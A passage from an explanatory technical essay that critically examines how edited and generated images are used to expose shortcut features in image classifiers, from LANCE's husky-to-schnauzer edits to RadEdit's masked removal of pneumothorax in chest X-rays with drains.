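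Metzen and colleagues use a second classifier to check for wrongly drawn objects, much as the vision transformers were used for the flies. An older network, VGG16, classified 25% of the generated orange minivans as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B only 1%, so the images must mostly have shown minivans. Metzen and colleagues then collected 16 real photographs that fitted the description. ConvNeXt-B misclassified six of them as snowplows, an error rate of 38% compared with 1% on the generated images. Even with only 16 photographs, that gap is far too large to be chance. The photographs may have differed from the prompt in ways that made them harder, but the generated images made this model look more reliable than it was on the real ones.

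When the group built a known error into a classifier, they found it far more reliably with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with versions 2.0 and 2.1, which followed the prompts less faithfully. Newer generators follow prompts better than any of these, which should help with combined attributes, but their default pictures are less varied, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe.

Researchers have since used prompt-based tests on vision-language models, usually with far fewer images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes testing 194 suspected cases with Stable Diffusion Ultra, using two sets of ten images per case. The 3,880 images cost $310.40. Sets this small can reveal only large effects. If the model makes no errors on one set, it must make at least four on the other for the one-sided exact p-value to fall below 0.05. The test would almost always miss an error as rare as the ResNet-50's bee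 answers, which occurred on one flower picture in 140.

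## Dog sleds and dog breeds: editing real photographs

Editing real photographs largely avoids the problem of a new insect in every picture. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test, from choosing the attribute to comparing the classifier's answers. In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly labeled a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled", but mislabeled it after the program turned the huskies into schnauzers. The researchers' tentative explanation is that few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling sleds.

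The search that found the flies on flowers started from failures. This program also edits photographs that the classifier labels correctly, so it can find correct answers that depend on an irrelevant feature.

### From a caption to an edited photograph

The program first runs BLIP-2, a captioning model, on the photograph. It requires a caption of at least 20 words because the later steps can only change what the caption mentions. A shortened caption for the sled photograph would be "huskies pulling a dog sled".

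A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject (huskies to schnauzers), the object, the background or weather, an adjective, or the "domain" (a photo to a painting). The group had GPT-3.5 write about 600 examples and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, on them. When they checked 500 edited captions by hand, 89% had the kind of change they had asked for. Two text filters then discard edits whose new words are too close in meaning to the class name, because these might change the correct answer, or too close to the old words, because these would change nothing.

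Next, the program has to find noise from which the generator can rebuild the photograph. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, explain why simply running the sampling steps backwards is not accurate enough. At each step, the generator combines two estimates of the noise:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = w\,\varepsilon(z_t, C) + (1 - w)\,\varepsilon(z_t, \varnothing).$$

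Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $C$ is the encoded caption, $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt, and $w$ sets how strongly the caption guides the image. At $w = 1$ the empty prompt has no effect, and the backward run makes only small errors. Editing needs stronger guidance, usually $w = 7.5$. This multiplies the two estimates by 7.5 and −6.5, which magnifies those errors.

Null-text inversion therefore runs backwards at $w = 1$ and records each latent $z^*_t$. It then runs forwards at $w = 7.5$ and, at every step, adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt to bring the next latent as close as possible to the recorded one:

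$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \big\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar{z}_t, \varnothing_t, C) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the latent that the forward run has reached. The caption and the generator stay as they were, so a user can still edit the photograph by changing words. In 2023 the procedure took about a minute per photograph on one data-centre graphics card, and a single inversion could serve for many edits.

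To make the edit, the program replaces "huskies" with "schnauzers" in the caption and runs forwards again using prompt-to-prompt. It reuses the cross-attention maps from the original caption, which should place the schnauzers where the huskies stood. For some of the steps, it also reuses self-attention maps, which relate parts of the image to one another. Reusing them for longer preserves more of the layout, but changing the weather requires more freedom than changing the breed. No one setting suits every edit, so the program tries six, from 40% to 90% of the steps, and checks the results with CLIP.

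CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The check is CLIP directional similarity, a measure that the group credits to Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, a method for adapting an image generator to a new style from a text description. For an original image $x$ with caption $c$, and an edited image $x'$ with caption $c'$, it is

$$s = \frac{\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x)\big) \cdot \big(E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big)}{\lVert E_I(x') - E_I(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(c') - E_T(c) \rVert},$$

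where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The value is 1 if the picture changed in exactly the same direction as the caption and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. The program keeps images that score above 0.2. (The published equation is one minus this quantity. Keeping high values of that would favour edits that went the wrong way, so the "one minus" is presumably a slip.)

An edit can pass a threshold of 0.2 while also changing much that the caption doesn't mention. At that score, the part of the image's change perpendicular to the caption's change is $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2}/0.2$, or about 4.9, times as large as the part parallel to it. Some of this is harmless, because images and captions don't align perfectly in CLIP even when an edit is flawless. But an edit that produced schnauzers and also shrank the sled could still pass. The program also requires the edited image to resemble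 the original overall and to match the new caption better than the old one, but neither condition specifically checks that the sled is unchanged.

### Accuracy on the edited images

The group used the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of objects that classifiers tend to recognise from their surroundings, including dog sleds, howler monkeys and hockey pucks. Each class has 50 validation photographs. The program used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, to make a test set of 781 edited images. The group tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, plus CLIP used as a classifier. All four are old designs by 2026 standards.

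For comparison, the group measured accuracy on plain reconstructions and on random edits. In a random edit, a language model replaces one randomly chosen word of the caption with another that fits the sentence, and the same image editor changes the image to match.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy on originals | Change on reconstructions | Change on random edits | Change on LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
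| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 0.0 | −1.0 | −5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 0.0 | −3.5 | −6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | −0.2 | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | −0.4 | −6.1 | −8.0 |

All four models did worse on the LANCE edits, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with 576 originals, 387 random edits and 781 LANCE edits. The percentages can't come from all 750 originals, because 56.25% of 750 is not a whole number. If every image were independent, an approximate 95% interval for the drop would be 1 to 10 points for ResNet-50 and just above 0 to 8 points for ConvNeXt.

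The unequal numbers also mean the comparison isn't paired, although every edited image has an original. Prabhu and colleagues average the two sets separately, so a photograph with three surviving edits counts three times in one average and once in the other. The program produced many more edits for some classes, such as swimming caps, than for others, such as hockey pucks. Edited swimming caps were among the hardest images for every model. If the originals were hard too, some of the measured fall comes from having more swimming caps in the edited set. Comparing each edit with its own source photograph would remove this problem without new images.

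### What the reconstruction control leaves out

Prabhu and colleagues argue that image generation did not cause the fall in accuracy, because accuracy on the reconstructions was almost the same as on the originals. That comparison rules out damage from encoding a photograph and rebuilding it with the same caption. But accuracy is a net figure, so it can hide answers that changed in opposite directions, as they did when Dash and colleagues brightened faces.

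More seriously, null-text inversion adjusts the empty prompt specifically to reproduce the original photograph. To edit the image, the program changes the caption but keeps the adjustments it made for the old one, so the reconstruction shows the editor at its best. Mokady and colleagues inverted 100 photographs using captions drawn at random from the dataset, and the reconstructions were nearly as good as the generator's own encoder and decoder allow. A near-perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the caption fits the picture or that the editor can find the dogs. Mokady and colleagues recommend that the original caption mention whatever the user wants to edit, so that the attention maps cover the right region.

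Distances between sets of images also indicate that the reconstructions changed much less than the images they were meant to control for. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of a neural network's features across two sets, and identical sets score 0. Compared with the originals, the reconstructions scored 13.6, the random edits 51.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. Part of the gap between reconstructions and edits is intended, since schnauzers should look different from huskies.

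Random edits are a closer match to the LANCE edits, because they go through the same editor and end up about as far from the originals. Compared with random edits, the LANCE edits lowered accuracy by a further 4.8 points for ResNet-50, 2.9 for ViT-B, 4.6 for ConvNeXt and 1.9 for CLIP. The 95% margins on these differences are 4 to 6 points, so most of the differences could be chance. For CLIP, random edits lowered accuracy three quarters as much as the LANCE edits did. Random edits are also an imperfect control, because replacing a random word changes the image's content, some of which may matter to the classifier.

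A stricter control for the sled photograph would replace the huskies with other huskies, using the same settings as for the schnauzers. Another would turn the schnauzers back into huskies. If the classifier's confidence in "dog sled" then recovered, accumulated damage from editing would be an unlikely cause of the original drop.

### How much broken labels could explain

Fifteen people from outside the group rated 50 edited images, ten for each kind of edit. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average scores were 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the requested change was visible, and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to the request. The original label was still plausible in 95% of the ratings. Prabhu and colleagues take this as evidence that their filters work, and say that failures can confound a fall in accuracy but are too rare to matter much.

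Whether 5% is rare enough depends on the size of the effect. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the originals and $b$ the share of edits that break the label. If the model would have been right on a fraction $a$ of the images with broken labels, and the scorer now marks all of them wrong, accuracy falls by $a \times b$. For ResNet-50, that is 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 percentage points.

| Model | Measured fall | Largest fall from 5% broken labels |
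|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Broken labels could therefore account for all of ConvNeXt's fall and about two thirds of ResNet-50's. This is the worst case if 5% of labels are broken. The real effect may be smaller, because the models may still have given the original label for some of the broken images, and some of the 5% may reflect a single rater disagreeing with the others. But the 5% is an estimate from only 50 images. At a rate of 9%, the worst case for ResNet-50 would be 7 points, which is more than its whole measured fall.

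Changing the background affected the classifiers' confidence most, followed by changing the domain. These two kinds of edit also had the lowest label scores, at 93% each, and background edits scored lowest for making the requested change, sometimes because the editor altered the wrong region. With ten images of each kind, these differences could be chance. If they are real, the classifiers may be most sensitive to backgrounds, or the editor may handle backgrounds worst.

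Most of the broken labels probably came from the image editor, because the caption filter missed only 1.6% of the edits it should have caught. The worst examples come from both stages. For the class "space bar", the language model changed "typewriter" to "stapler", which has no space bar. For the class "miniskirt", the caption edit changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman", but the image editor changed her clothes as well as her age. The group concedes that this image is not strictly a counterfactual, since several attributes changed together. In the chest X-ray work covered in the next section, such double changes make the test invalid.

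After raters objected to some stereotyped edits, such as one that made people look like a different race when the caption changed to "athletes", the group looked through all 781 images and removed eight more. During that review, they could easily have marked and counted the images whose labels no longer fitted, then recalculated the accuracy without them.

### A breed name can be a correct answer

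Even if the edit leaves the sled untouched, the husky-to-schnauzer result has another explanation. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, and each photograph has only one official label. If the classifier predicts "schnauzer" for a sled pulled by schnauzers, it has correctly identified something in the picture, but the prediction counts as an error.

Prabhu and colleagues' results for the original husky photograph show this competition between labels. ResNet-50 gave "dog sled" 53%, and "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" a combined 37%. When golden retrievers replaced the huskies, "dog sled" got no more than 3%. With Pomeranians, the top three labels were all dog breeds, and the first got 99.7%.

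These percentages have to add up to 100, because the classifier converts its raw scores $s_k$ into confidences by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A class can therefore lose confidence without any change in its own raw score. Suppose the classifier recognises the new breed so easily that the breed's term in the sum is ten times what the two husky breeds had together. The shares change from 53 : 37 : 10 to 53 : 370 : 10, and "dog sled" drops from 53% to 12% even though its raw score is the same. Competition alone is a less plausible explanation for the Pomeranians, because "dog sled" ended up at about 0.1% or less, which would require the breed's term to grow more than a thousandfold. In that picture, the raw score for the sled may well have fallen too.

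Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023), a news item about the project, says the models associate dog sleds almost exclusively with huskies. Consistent with this, Prabhu and colleagues found that confidence also fell considerably when they changed the huskies to other popular sled-dog breeds. But competition between labels would cause the same fall for any breed that has its own class. The result also fits poorly with the idea that schnauzers fail because they were missing from the training photographs, since those presumably included other sled dogs. Counting the breeds in ImageNet's pictures of dog sleds would test that idea. Reporting the raw score for "dog sled" before and after each edit would show whether the sled itself had become harder to recognise.

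Top-5 accuracy gives a rough check for all 15 classes. It counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels, so a single breed name scoring above "dog sled" does not by itself make the answer wrong. By this measure, the models lost 2.6 to 3.6 points on the LANCE edits and 2.1 to 3.6 points on the random ones, and ResNet-50 and CLIP lost more on the random edits. The LANCE edits were harder for every model in the top-1 results, but that clear order disappears in the top-5 results.

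The group's better example of an irrelevant feature is the colour of the leaves around a black howler monkey. When the program turned the green leaves orange, the classifier's answer changed from "howler monkey", with 98% confidence, to "gorilla", with 75%. There is no gorilla in the picture, so "gorilla" can't be another correct label. If the program left the monkey unaltered, the change in the leaves caused the error. The group also notes that Hard ImageNet independently shows that classifiers use background colour to recognise this monkey.

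### Confidence that moves in either direction

To rank the kinds of edit, Prabhu and colleagues measured how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label changed:

$$\Delta p = \lvert p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x') \rvert.$$

They measured confidence because an edit can weaken an answer without changing it, and they used the absolute value to catch features that help a classifier as well as ones that hurt it. Both reasons are sound, but an absolute change can never be negative, so random variation adds to the average instead of cancelling out. If editing raised confidence by 5 points on half the images and lowered it by 5 on the other half, the average change would be 0 but the average absolute change would be 5. An edit that disturbs more of the picture will look more important even if the attribute has no effect, which is another reason to doubt the ranking that puts backgrounds first.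 The average absolute change on reconstructions would give a minimum level of noise for comparison, and the average signed change would show whether the attribute helps or hurts.

The group also used $\Delta p$ to look for weaknesses specific to one class. The program clustered similar caption edits and displayed the clusters with the largest average change. The largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, so any pattern found this way needs a new test. The group ran one for sunglasses, where changing a photo into a painting had lowered confidence. They applied the same edit to all 15 classes, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every class except baseball players. This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to sunglasses, but the cause could be either the painting style or the heavy editing needed to imitate it.

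They didn't do the same for seat belts, where the classifier's confidence fell after an edited caption changed the vehicle, for instance to a bus. In Georgia Tech's account, Prabhu concludes that models use the vehicle to recognise the belt. But in the published description of these images, the type of vehicle is "barely perceptible". If a person can hardly see that the car is now a bus, the classifier may be reacting to some other change, perhaps in the belt itself. Buses often have no seat belts, so a generator asked for a bus may also draw the belt badly or leave it out.

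### CLIP as filter and test subject

CLIP filters the edited images for the test set, and it is also one of the four models being tested. The directional check keeps images whose CLIP encodings changed in the same way as the caption's, and another check keeps those that CLIP matches better with the new caption than with the old. These checks tend to remove images whose CLIP encodings barely changed, which could exaggerate CLIP's loss of accuracy, the largest of the four. The requirement that the edited image still resemble the original works in the opposite direction, because it removes the images whose CLIP encodings changed most.

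Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that every pretrained model in their pipeline has its own biases, which are very difficult to control for. But someone could test the effect of this particular overlap by filtering the images with a different encoder and checking whether CLIP still has the largest fall. Until then, CLIP's 8-point fall is not comparable with the falls of the other three.

### Newer editors and stricter rules

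*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) cites Prabhu's work among others and objects that text-guided editing often gives too little control for counterfactual reasoning about real scenes. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts null-text inversion to change the style of a photograph.

Tests that use newer instruction editors still need controls. In the 2026 test with Qwen-Image-Edit described earlier, more than a third of the apparent effect came from the processing itself. That share includes answers that changed in either direction, so it isn't comparable with the near-zero changes in accuracy on LANCE's reconstructions.

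Unlike CLIP directional similarity, a newer check can locate where the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* uses a detector to find the object named in the instruction and a segmentation model to trace its outline. The outline comes from the original image if the editor replaces or removes something, and from the edited image if it adds something. The program then measures how much changed inside and outside the outline, allowing for slight shifts of the whole frame. On the sled photograph, this should catch a shrunken sled that passed the CLIP filter, but it would miss a harness that vanished from a dog's back. Precise outlines are also needed when the model under test labels every pixel, as in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026), because an edit that moves an object's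 edge also changes the correct labels there.

Another approach is to change the correct answer on purpose. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) does this to make training data for vision-language models. Given a photograph and a multiple-choice question, a model picks one of the wrong answers and writes an instruction to change a single object or attribute so that this answer becomes correct. The rules reject any edit that would leave two plausible answers, as a sled pulled by schnauzers would. The editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%), at a total cost of about 643 yuan, or about 0.15 yuan per usable image.

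An editor following the same rules could make a useful companion to the schnauzer edit by keeping the huskies and replacing the sled with a wheeled cart, then asking the model what the dogs are pulling. A model that still answered "a sled" would be relying on the dogs or their surroundings. Using this question for both edits would also keep breed names from competing with "sled" as answers.

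## Collapsed lungs and chest drains: edits that change two things at once

Some of the sled and miniskirt edits changed more than the caption specified, which made the results harder to interpret. The same kind of mistake in editing chest X-rays can make a badly flawed classifier look sound.

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which makes part or all of the lung collapse. On an X-ray it appears as a dark region at the lung's edge, without the fine white texture of lung tissue, and a small one is easy to miss. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up as two thin parallel white lines. If most of the drains in a training set belong to patients with a collapsed lung, a classifier can score well by detecting the tube.

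Such a classifier would raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has re-expanded but who still has the drain. It would also tend to miss a new, untreated collapse, which is the more dangerous error. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) shows heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a pneumothorax classifier, which responded to the tips of catheters. This fault can be avoided. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, report a classifier that did about equally well with and without drains.

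A heat map doesn't show how many errors the drain causes. Counting them requires X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, and these are rare. They make up 1% of CANDID-PTX, a chest X-ray collection used in *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers therefore made more by editing the pneumothorax out of X-rays that showed both.

### When the editor removes the drain too

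The edit has to remove the air around the lung and leave the drain in place. But the editor's underlying generator was trained on X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs also occur together, so a request for a normal chest may remove both the air and the drain.

Suppose a classifier responds only to drains. If an edit removes the pneumothorax and the drain, the classifier answers "no pneumothorax", which is correct. Let $q$ be the share of edits that lose the drain. The measured accuracy is then

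$$A = (1 - q)\,A_{\text{drain kept}} + q\,A_{\text{drain lost}}.$$

For this classifier, $A_{\text{drain kept}}$ is 0 and $A_{\text{drain lost}}$ is 1, so $A = q$. An editor that lost the drain 90% of the time would give a useless classifier a score of 90%. The edited images wouldn't look wrong, because the pneumothorax is gone, the chest looks normal and the label is right.

If Imagen drew more hoverflies whenever a prompt mentioned flowers, that correlation would have exaggerated the flower's effect. Here a correlation has the opposite effect. The generator shares it with the classifier under test, so the edit removes the feature that would have exposed the classifier's fault.

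### Two masks

RadEdit prevents this with two masks, which outline regions of the image. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The user also supplies a prompt, usually "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the standard phrase in reports on normal chests. The generator is a latent diffusion model that the group trained on 487,680 X-rays from three collections, using radiologists' summaries or lists of findings as captions.

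The program first inverts the X-ray by a method called DDPM inversion. It makes a series of noisy copies, each with its own independent noise $\tilde{\varepsilon}_t$:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_t,$$

where $x_0$ is the encoded X-ray and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of it survives at step $t$. For each pair of neighbouring copies, it then works out the random term that would carry the sampler exactly from one to the next:

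$$z_t = \frac{\hat{x}_{t-1} - \hat{\mu}_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the sampler's prediction of the next latent and $\sigma_t$ is the size of its random part. Running the sampler forwards with the stored $z_t$ and the original prompt returns the original X-ray.

To make the edit, the program starts from the noisiest copy and does the following at every step:

1. It estimates the noise with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and sets the guidance to 15, twice the usual strength, to remove the disease completely.
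2. It uses the strongly guided estimate inside the edit mask and the empty-prompt estimate everywhere else: $\varepsilon_t = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \varepsilon_{\text{guided}} + (1 - m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \varepsilon_{\text{empty}}$.
3. It takes one denoising step, adding the stored $z_t$.
4. Inside the keep mask, it discards the result and puts back the noisy copy of the original that it stored for that step. Outside the keep mask, the result stands.

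The guidance acts only inside the edit mask, so the prompt doesn't have to describe the rest of the chest. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which lets the edited region blend into its surroundings. The program restores the drain at every step, so it redraws the nearby tissue with the real drain already in place.

The two masks can overlap, and often must when there is a drain, because the tube sits in the space that holds the air. Where they overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because the program applies it last. The group also widened the masks by five pixels in every direction because the hand-drawn outlines tended to cut off the edges. A thin strip of the original dark air could therefore remain beside the tube. If a classifier reported a collapsed lung because of that strip, the result would not be entirely a false positive.

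### What goes wrong with LANCE and DiffEdit

LANCE edits the whole image by changing its caption, without a mask. Pérez-García and colleagues tried this with their own X-ray generator and hand-written prompts. In one example, the prompt for a normal chest removed both the pneumothorax and the drain. In another, the prompt "No pneumothorax" left most of the drain but turned the pneumothorax into something like a wire. This second edit also changed the heart and added parts of a face and arms, so the two X-rays no longer clearly showed the same patient.

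The group suggests that the generator, which had never seen images from this collection, was making them more like the images it had trained on. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't count how often LANCE lost the drain, so the $q$ in the formula above is unknown.

DiffEdit, a method that Couairon and colleagues published in 2023, does use a mask but draws it automatically. It compares the generator's predictions under the old and new prompts and edits only where they differ. On X-rays with a pneumothorax and a drain, its masks often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. A generator that associates drains with collapsed lungs will predict changes in both places. The group measured how well the masks overlapped with hand-drawn outlines using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. DiffEdit scored 18.4, and only 33.8 when the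 group used the correct outline to tune its settings for each image.

DiffEdit also can't change anything outside the mask, and drawing the mask by hand doesn't solve this. When the group used DiffEdit to add consolidation, a white patch where fluid or other material fills the lung, it left a dark gap between the patch and the heart.

The group did measure how much LANCE edits damage the outline of the lungs. They added edema, which is fluid in the lungs, to healthy X-rays and ran a lung-outlining model on the results. The model's Dice score was 95.5 on the unedited images. With DDPM inversion, it was 80.1 after LANCE edits and 93.9 after RadEdit edits. With the older DDIM inversion, it was 78.9 for LANCE and 86.2 for RadEdit. The newer inversion therefore added 7.7 points for RadEdit, which uses masks, but only 1.2 for LANCE, which doesn't.

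### Three stress tests

In the first test, all the X-rays positive for COVID-19 came from one collection, BIMCV, and all the negative ones from another, MIMIC-CXR. DeGrave and colleagues had shown that a classifier trained on such a mixture can tell the two sources apart by the letters that mark left and right or by the framing of the picture. The RadEdit team removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images inside boxes that came with the data, and kept everything outside the boxes fixed. Because the edit and keep masks left no area between them free to change, RadEdit works here much like DiffEdit with a hand-drawn mask.

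The second test involves chest drains. For each disease, the group also trained a comparison classifier on data that should make the shortcut less useful. For COVID-19, the negatives also came from BIMCV. For pneumothorax, the group trained the classifier on another collection, SIIM-ACR, and also trained it to outline the disease.

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
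|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (2,774 edits) | trained on biased data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax (629 edits) | trained on biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |

These are averages over five training runs. The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease", so an accuracy of 17.9% means false alarms on 82.1% of the patients with a drain. This problem was not visible in the accuracy on the real test set because only 16 of its 1,865 images showed a drain without a pneumothorax, and getting all 16 wrong would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

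In the third test, segmentation models traced the outline of the lungs. The group trained one model on MIMIC-Seg, a small set of mostly healthy chest X-rays, and a comparison model on CheXmask, a much larger and more varied set. They edited abnormalities into healthy X-rays, using the lung outlines as the edit mask. Because the edits shouldn't move the lungs, the original outlines remained the correct answers.

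| Images | Edited images | Dice, small healthy set | Dice, large varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Edema added | 787 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 744 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 1,577 | 85.9 | 88.1 |

This result is weaker than the other two. Adding a pacemaker lowered the first model's score by 12.4 points and the comparison model's by 8.2. Part of the loss they share may come from the edits, for instance if they shifted the lung border slightly. The extra loss from training on healthy chests is about 4 points for pacemakers and consolidation, and 2 for edema. The group's other measure, the distance between the predicted and true outlines, separates the models better. Adding a pacemaker increased that distance by 43.7 for the first model and 17.9 for the comparison model.

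### What the comparison classifier can rule out

When a flower edit fails, the measured effect usually shrinks. In the two disease tests, a failed edit makes the classifier look worse. If some pneumothorax remains after the edit, "pneumothorax" is the right answer, but the scorer counts it as an error.

Pérez-García and colleagues use the comparison classifier to argue that failed edits don't explain the result. It raised an alarm on 18.3% of the edited drain images, while the first classifier did so on 82.1%. Even if all of the 18.3% were failed edits, at least 63.8% of the edited images (82.1 − 18.3) raised an alarm only with the first classifier. For COVID-19, the same subtraction leaves 70.5%. These margins are large enough to make failed edits an unlikely explanation, as long as the comparison classifier would have detected any remaining disease.

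That is uncertain for COVID-19. The real test set had 384 positive and 500 negative images, so the comparison classifier could have missed 59% of the positives and still reached 74.4% accuracy. Running that classifier on the same X-rays before the edit would have shown how many answers the edit changed.

The source of the edited images may also be a problem. BIMCV's test split has only 384 positives, but there are 2,774 edited images, so the group probably made most of the edits from X-rays the classifier had trained on. A classifier that had memorized a patient as positive might give the same answer after the edit. Memorization can't fully explain the COVID-19 result, because the comparison classifier trained on the same positives and classified most of the edits as negative. The pneumothorax comparison is less secure, because its comparison classifier had trained on other patients.

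The paper doesn't report the most useful control, which would have been to remove the pneumothorax in the same way from X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) but no drain. Leftover disease and generator artifacts would have caused false alarms at a similar rate in both sets, so the difference between the two rates would have estimated the effect of the drain. The paper also doesn't report the opposite edit, removing the drain and keeping the pneumothorax, which would have tested for missed diagnoses.

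### Checks on real images and by readers

Real X-rays support the finding. Rueckel and colleagues, whose design the group followed, had already found that pneumothorax classifiers do much worse on real images with a drain and no pneumothorax. The RadEdit paper doesn't give its own classifier's score on the 16 real cases. Even that few would have allowed a rough check, because a classifier with 17.9% accuracy should get about 3 right and one with 93.3% about 15.

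The paper also doesn't report having radiologists read the edited images. The group filtered them with the same directional similarity score and threshold (0.2) as LANCE, but computed the score with BioViL-T, an image and text model for chest X-rays. They acknowledge that BioViL-T may be biased, and that the score doesn't detect the damage they saw from LANCE and DiffEdit.

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, later tested RadEdit independently on 240 requests to add or remove a finding. Two readers who didn't know which method had made each image judged 82.1% of the edits valid and found unintended changes in 7.1%. Afaq and Raza don't say whether the readers were radiologists. All the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, which was part of the original generator's training data, so RadEdit may do worse on unfamiliar collections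 such as CANDID-PTX.

Afaq and Raza also report that their own editor preserved 476 of 480 support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. That count is more informative for the drain test than an overall rate of unintended changes, because an editor could have a low overall rate and still remove the drain from most of the few images that have one.

### Where masks are hard to get

RadEdit assumes that the correlated features are mostly in different parts of the image. This holds well for a hospital's letter marker in the corner of an X-ray and less well for a tube inside the pocket of air. A mask also protects only what someone has outlined. If the edit changes a bandage or the patient's posture, and the classifier relies on it, the test can be confounded even when the drain is intact.

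Outlining drains takes time, and many collections don't record whether a drain is present. For CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training a drain classifier on a labelled subset, applying it to the rest, and discarding images with uncertain predictions. The classifier separated X-rays with and without drains only moderately well (an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on a test set of just 60 images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a better detector for another collection, with 97.1% accuracy, but nobody manually checked the labels it then assigned.

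Drain labels can also be missing for the patients who matter here, those without a pneumothorax. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) explains that one set of drain annotations covers only patients with a pneumothorax. A detector had to label the others, so its training examples included no drains in patients without a pneumothorax. If it learned to treat the disease as a sign of a drain, its labels would show the same correlation as the classifier's predictions.

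Later users of RadEdit have avoided hand-drawn outlines. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives it automatically estimated masks for each disease, and *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) describes edits guided by the prompt. This saves work, but it also removes the safeguard that made the drain test possible, unless something else protects the drain.

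### A detector in place of a mask

In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) use an artifact detector, a second classifier that only has to say whether an unwanted feature is present. Training it takes a yes or no for each image instead of an outline. Their method belongs to the family that searches for a realistic change that flips a classifier's answer. Left to itself, such a search will use whatever shortcut the classifier has learned. At each denoising step, the program therefore adjusts the image to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

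$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}.$$

The first penalty is high until the classifier gives the new diagnosis. The second is high if the detector's result for the artifact changes, and the third is high if the image stops resembling the original.

The group tested this on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, in two versions of CheXpert. In one, they drew a black dot on 90% of the diseased chests and 10% of the healthy ones. In the other, real support devices appeared in the same proportions. Without the detector, the program just added a dot when it had to turn a healthy chest into a diseased one.

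| Data | Method | Classifier's answer flipped | Artifact unchanged, by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | without detector | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| Dots | with detector | 100% | 97.8% |
| Devices | without detector | 97.0% | 76.3% |
| Devices | with detector | 89.0% | 99.0% |

The last column is probably too favourable, because a detector that guided the edits also appears to have scored them. A detector can classify an image as containing a device because of changes that a person wouldn't recognise as one. This detector was also least accurate on healthy patients with a device, the group that matters most for the drain test, at 79.2% compared with 88.7% to 91.8% for the other three groups. Fathi and colleagues add that if an image has several artifacts, the detector may protect only some of them, and that the method leaves small changes across the whole image. RadEdit at least restores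 the original latent within its keep mask.

The edits also depend on the classifier under study, so the flip rate doesn't measure how many errors the device causes. A detector could be used more directly to check images after a RadEdit-style edit and discard those in which it no longer finds the drain.

### Attributes spread over the whole image

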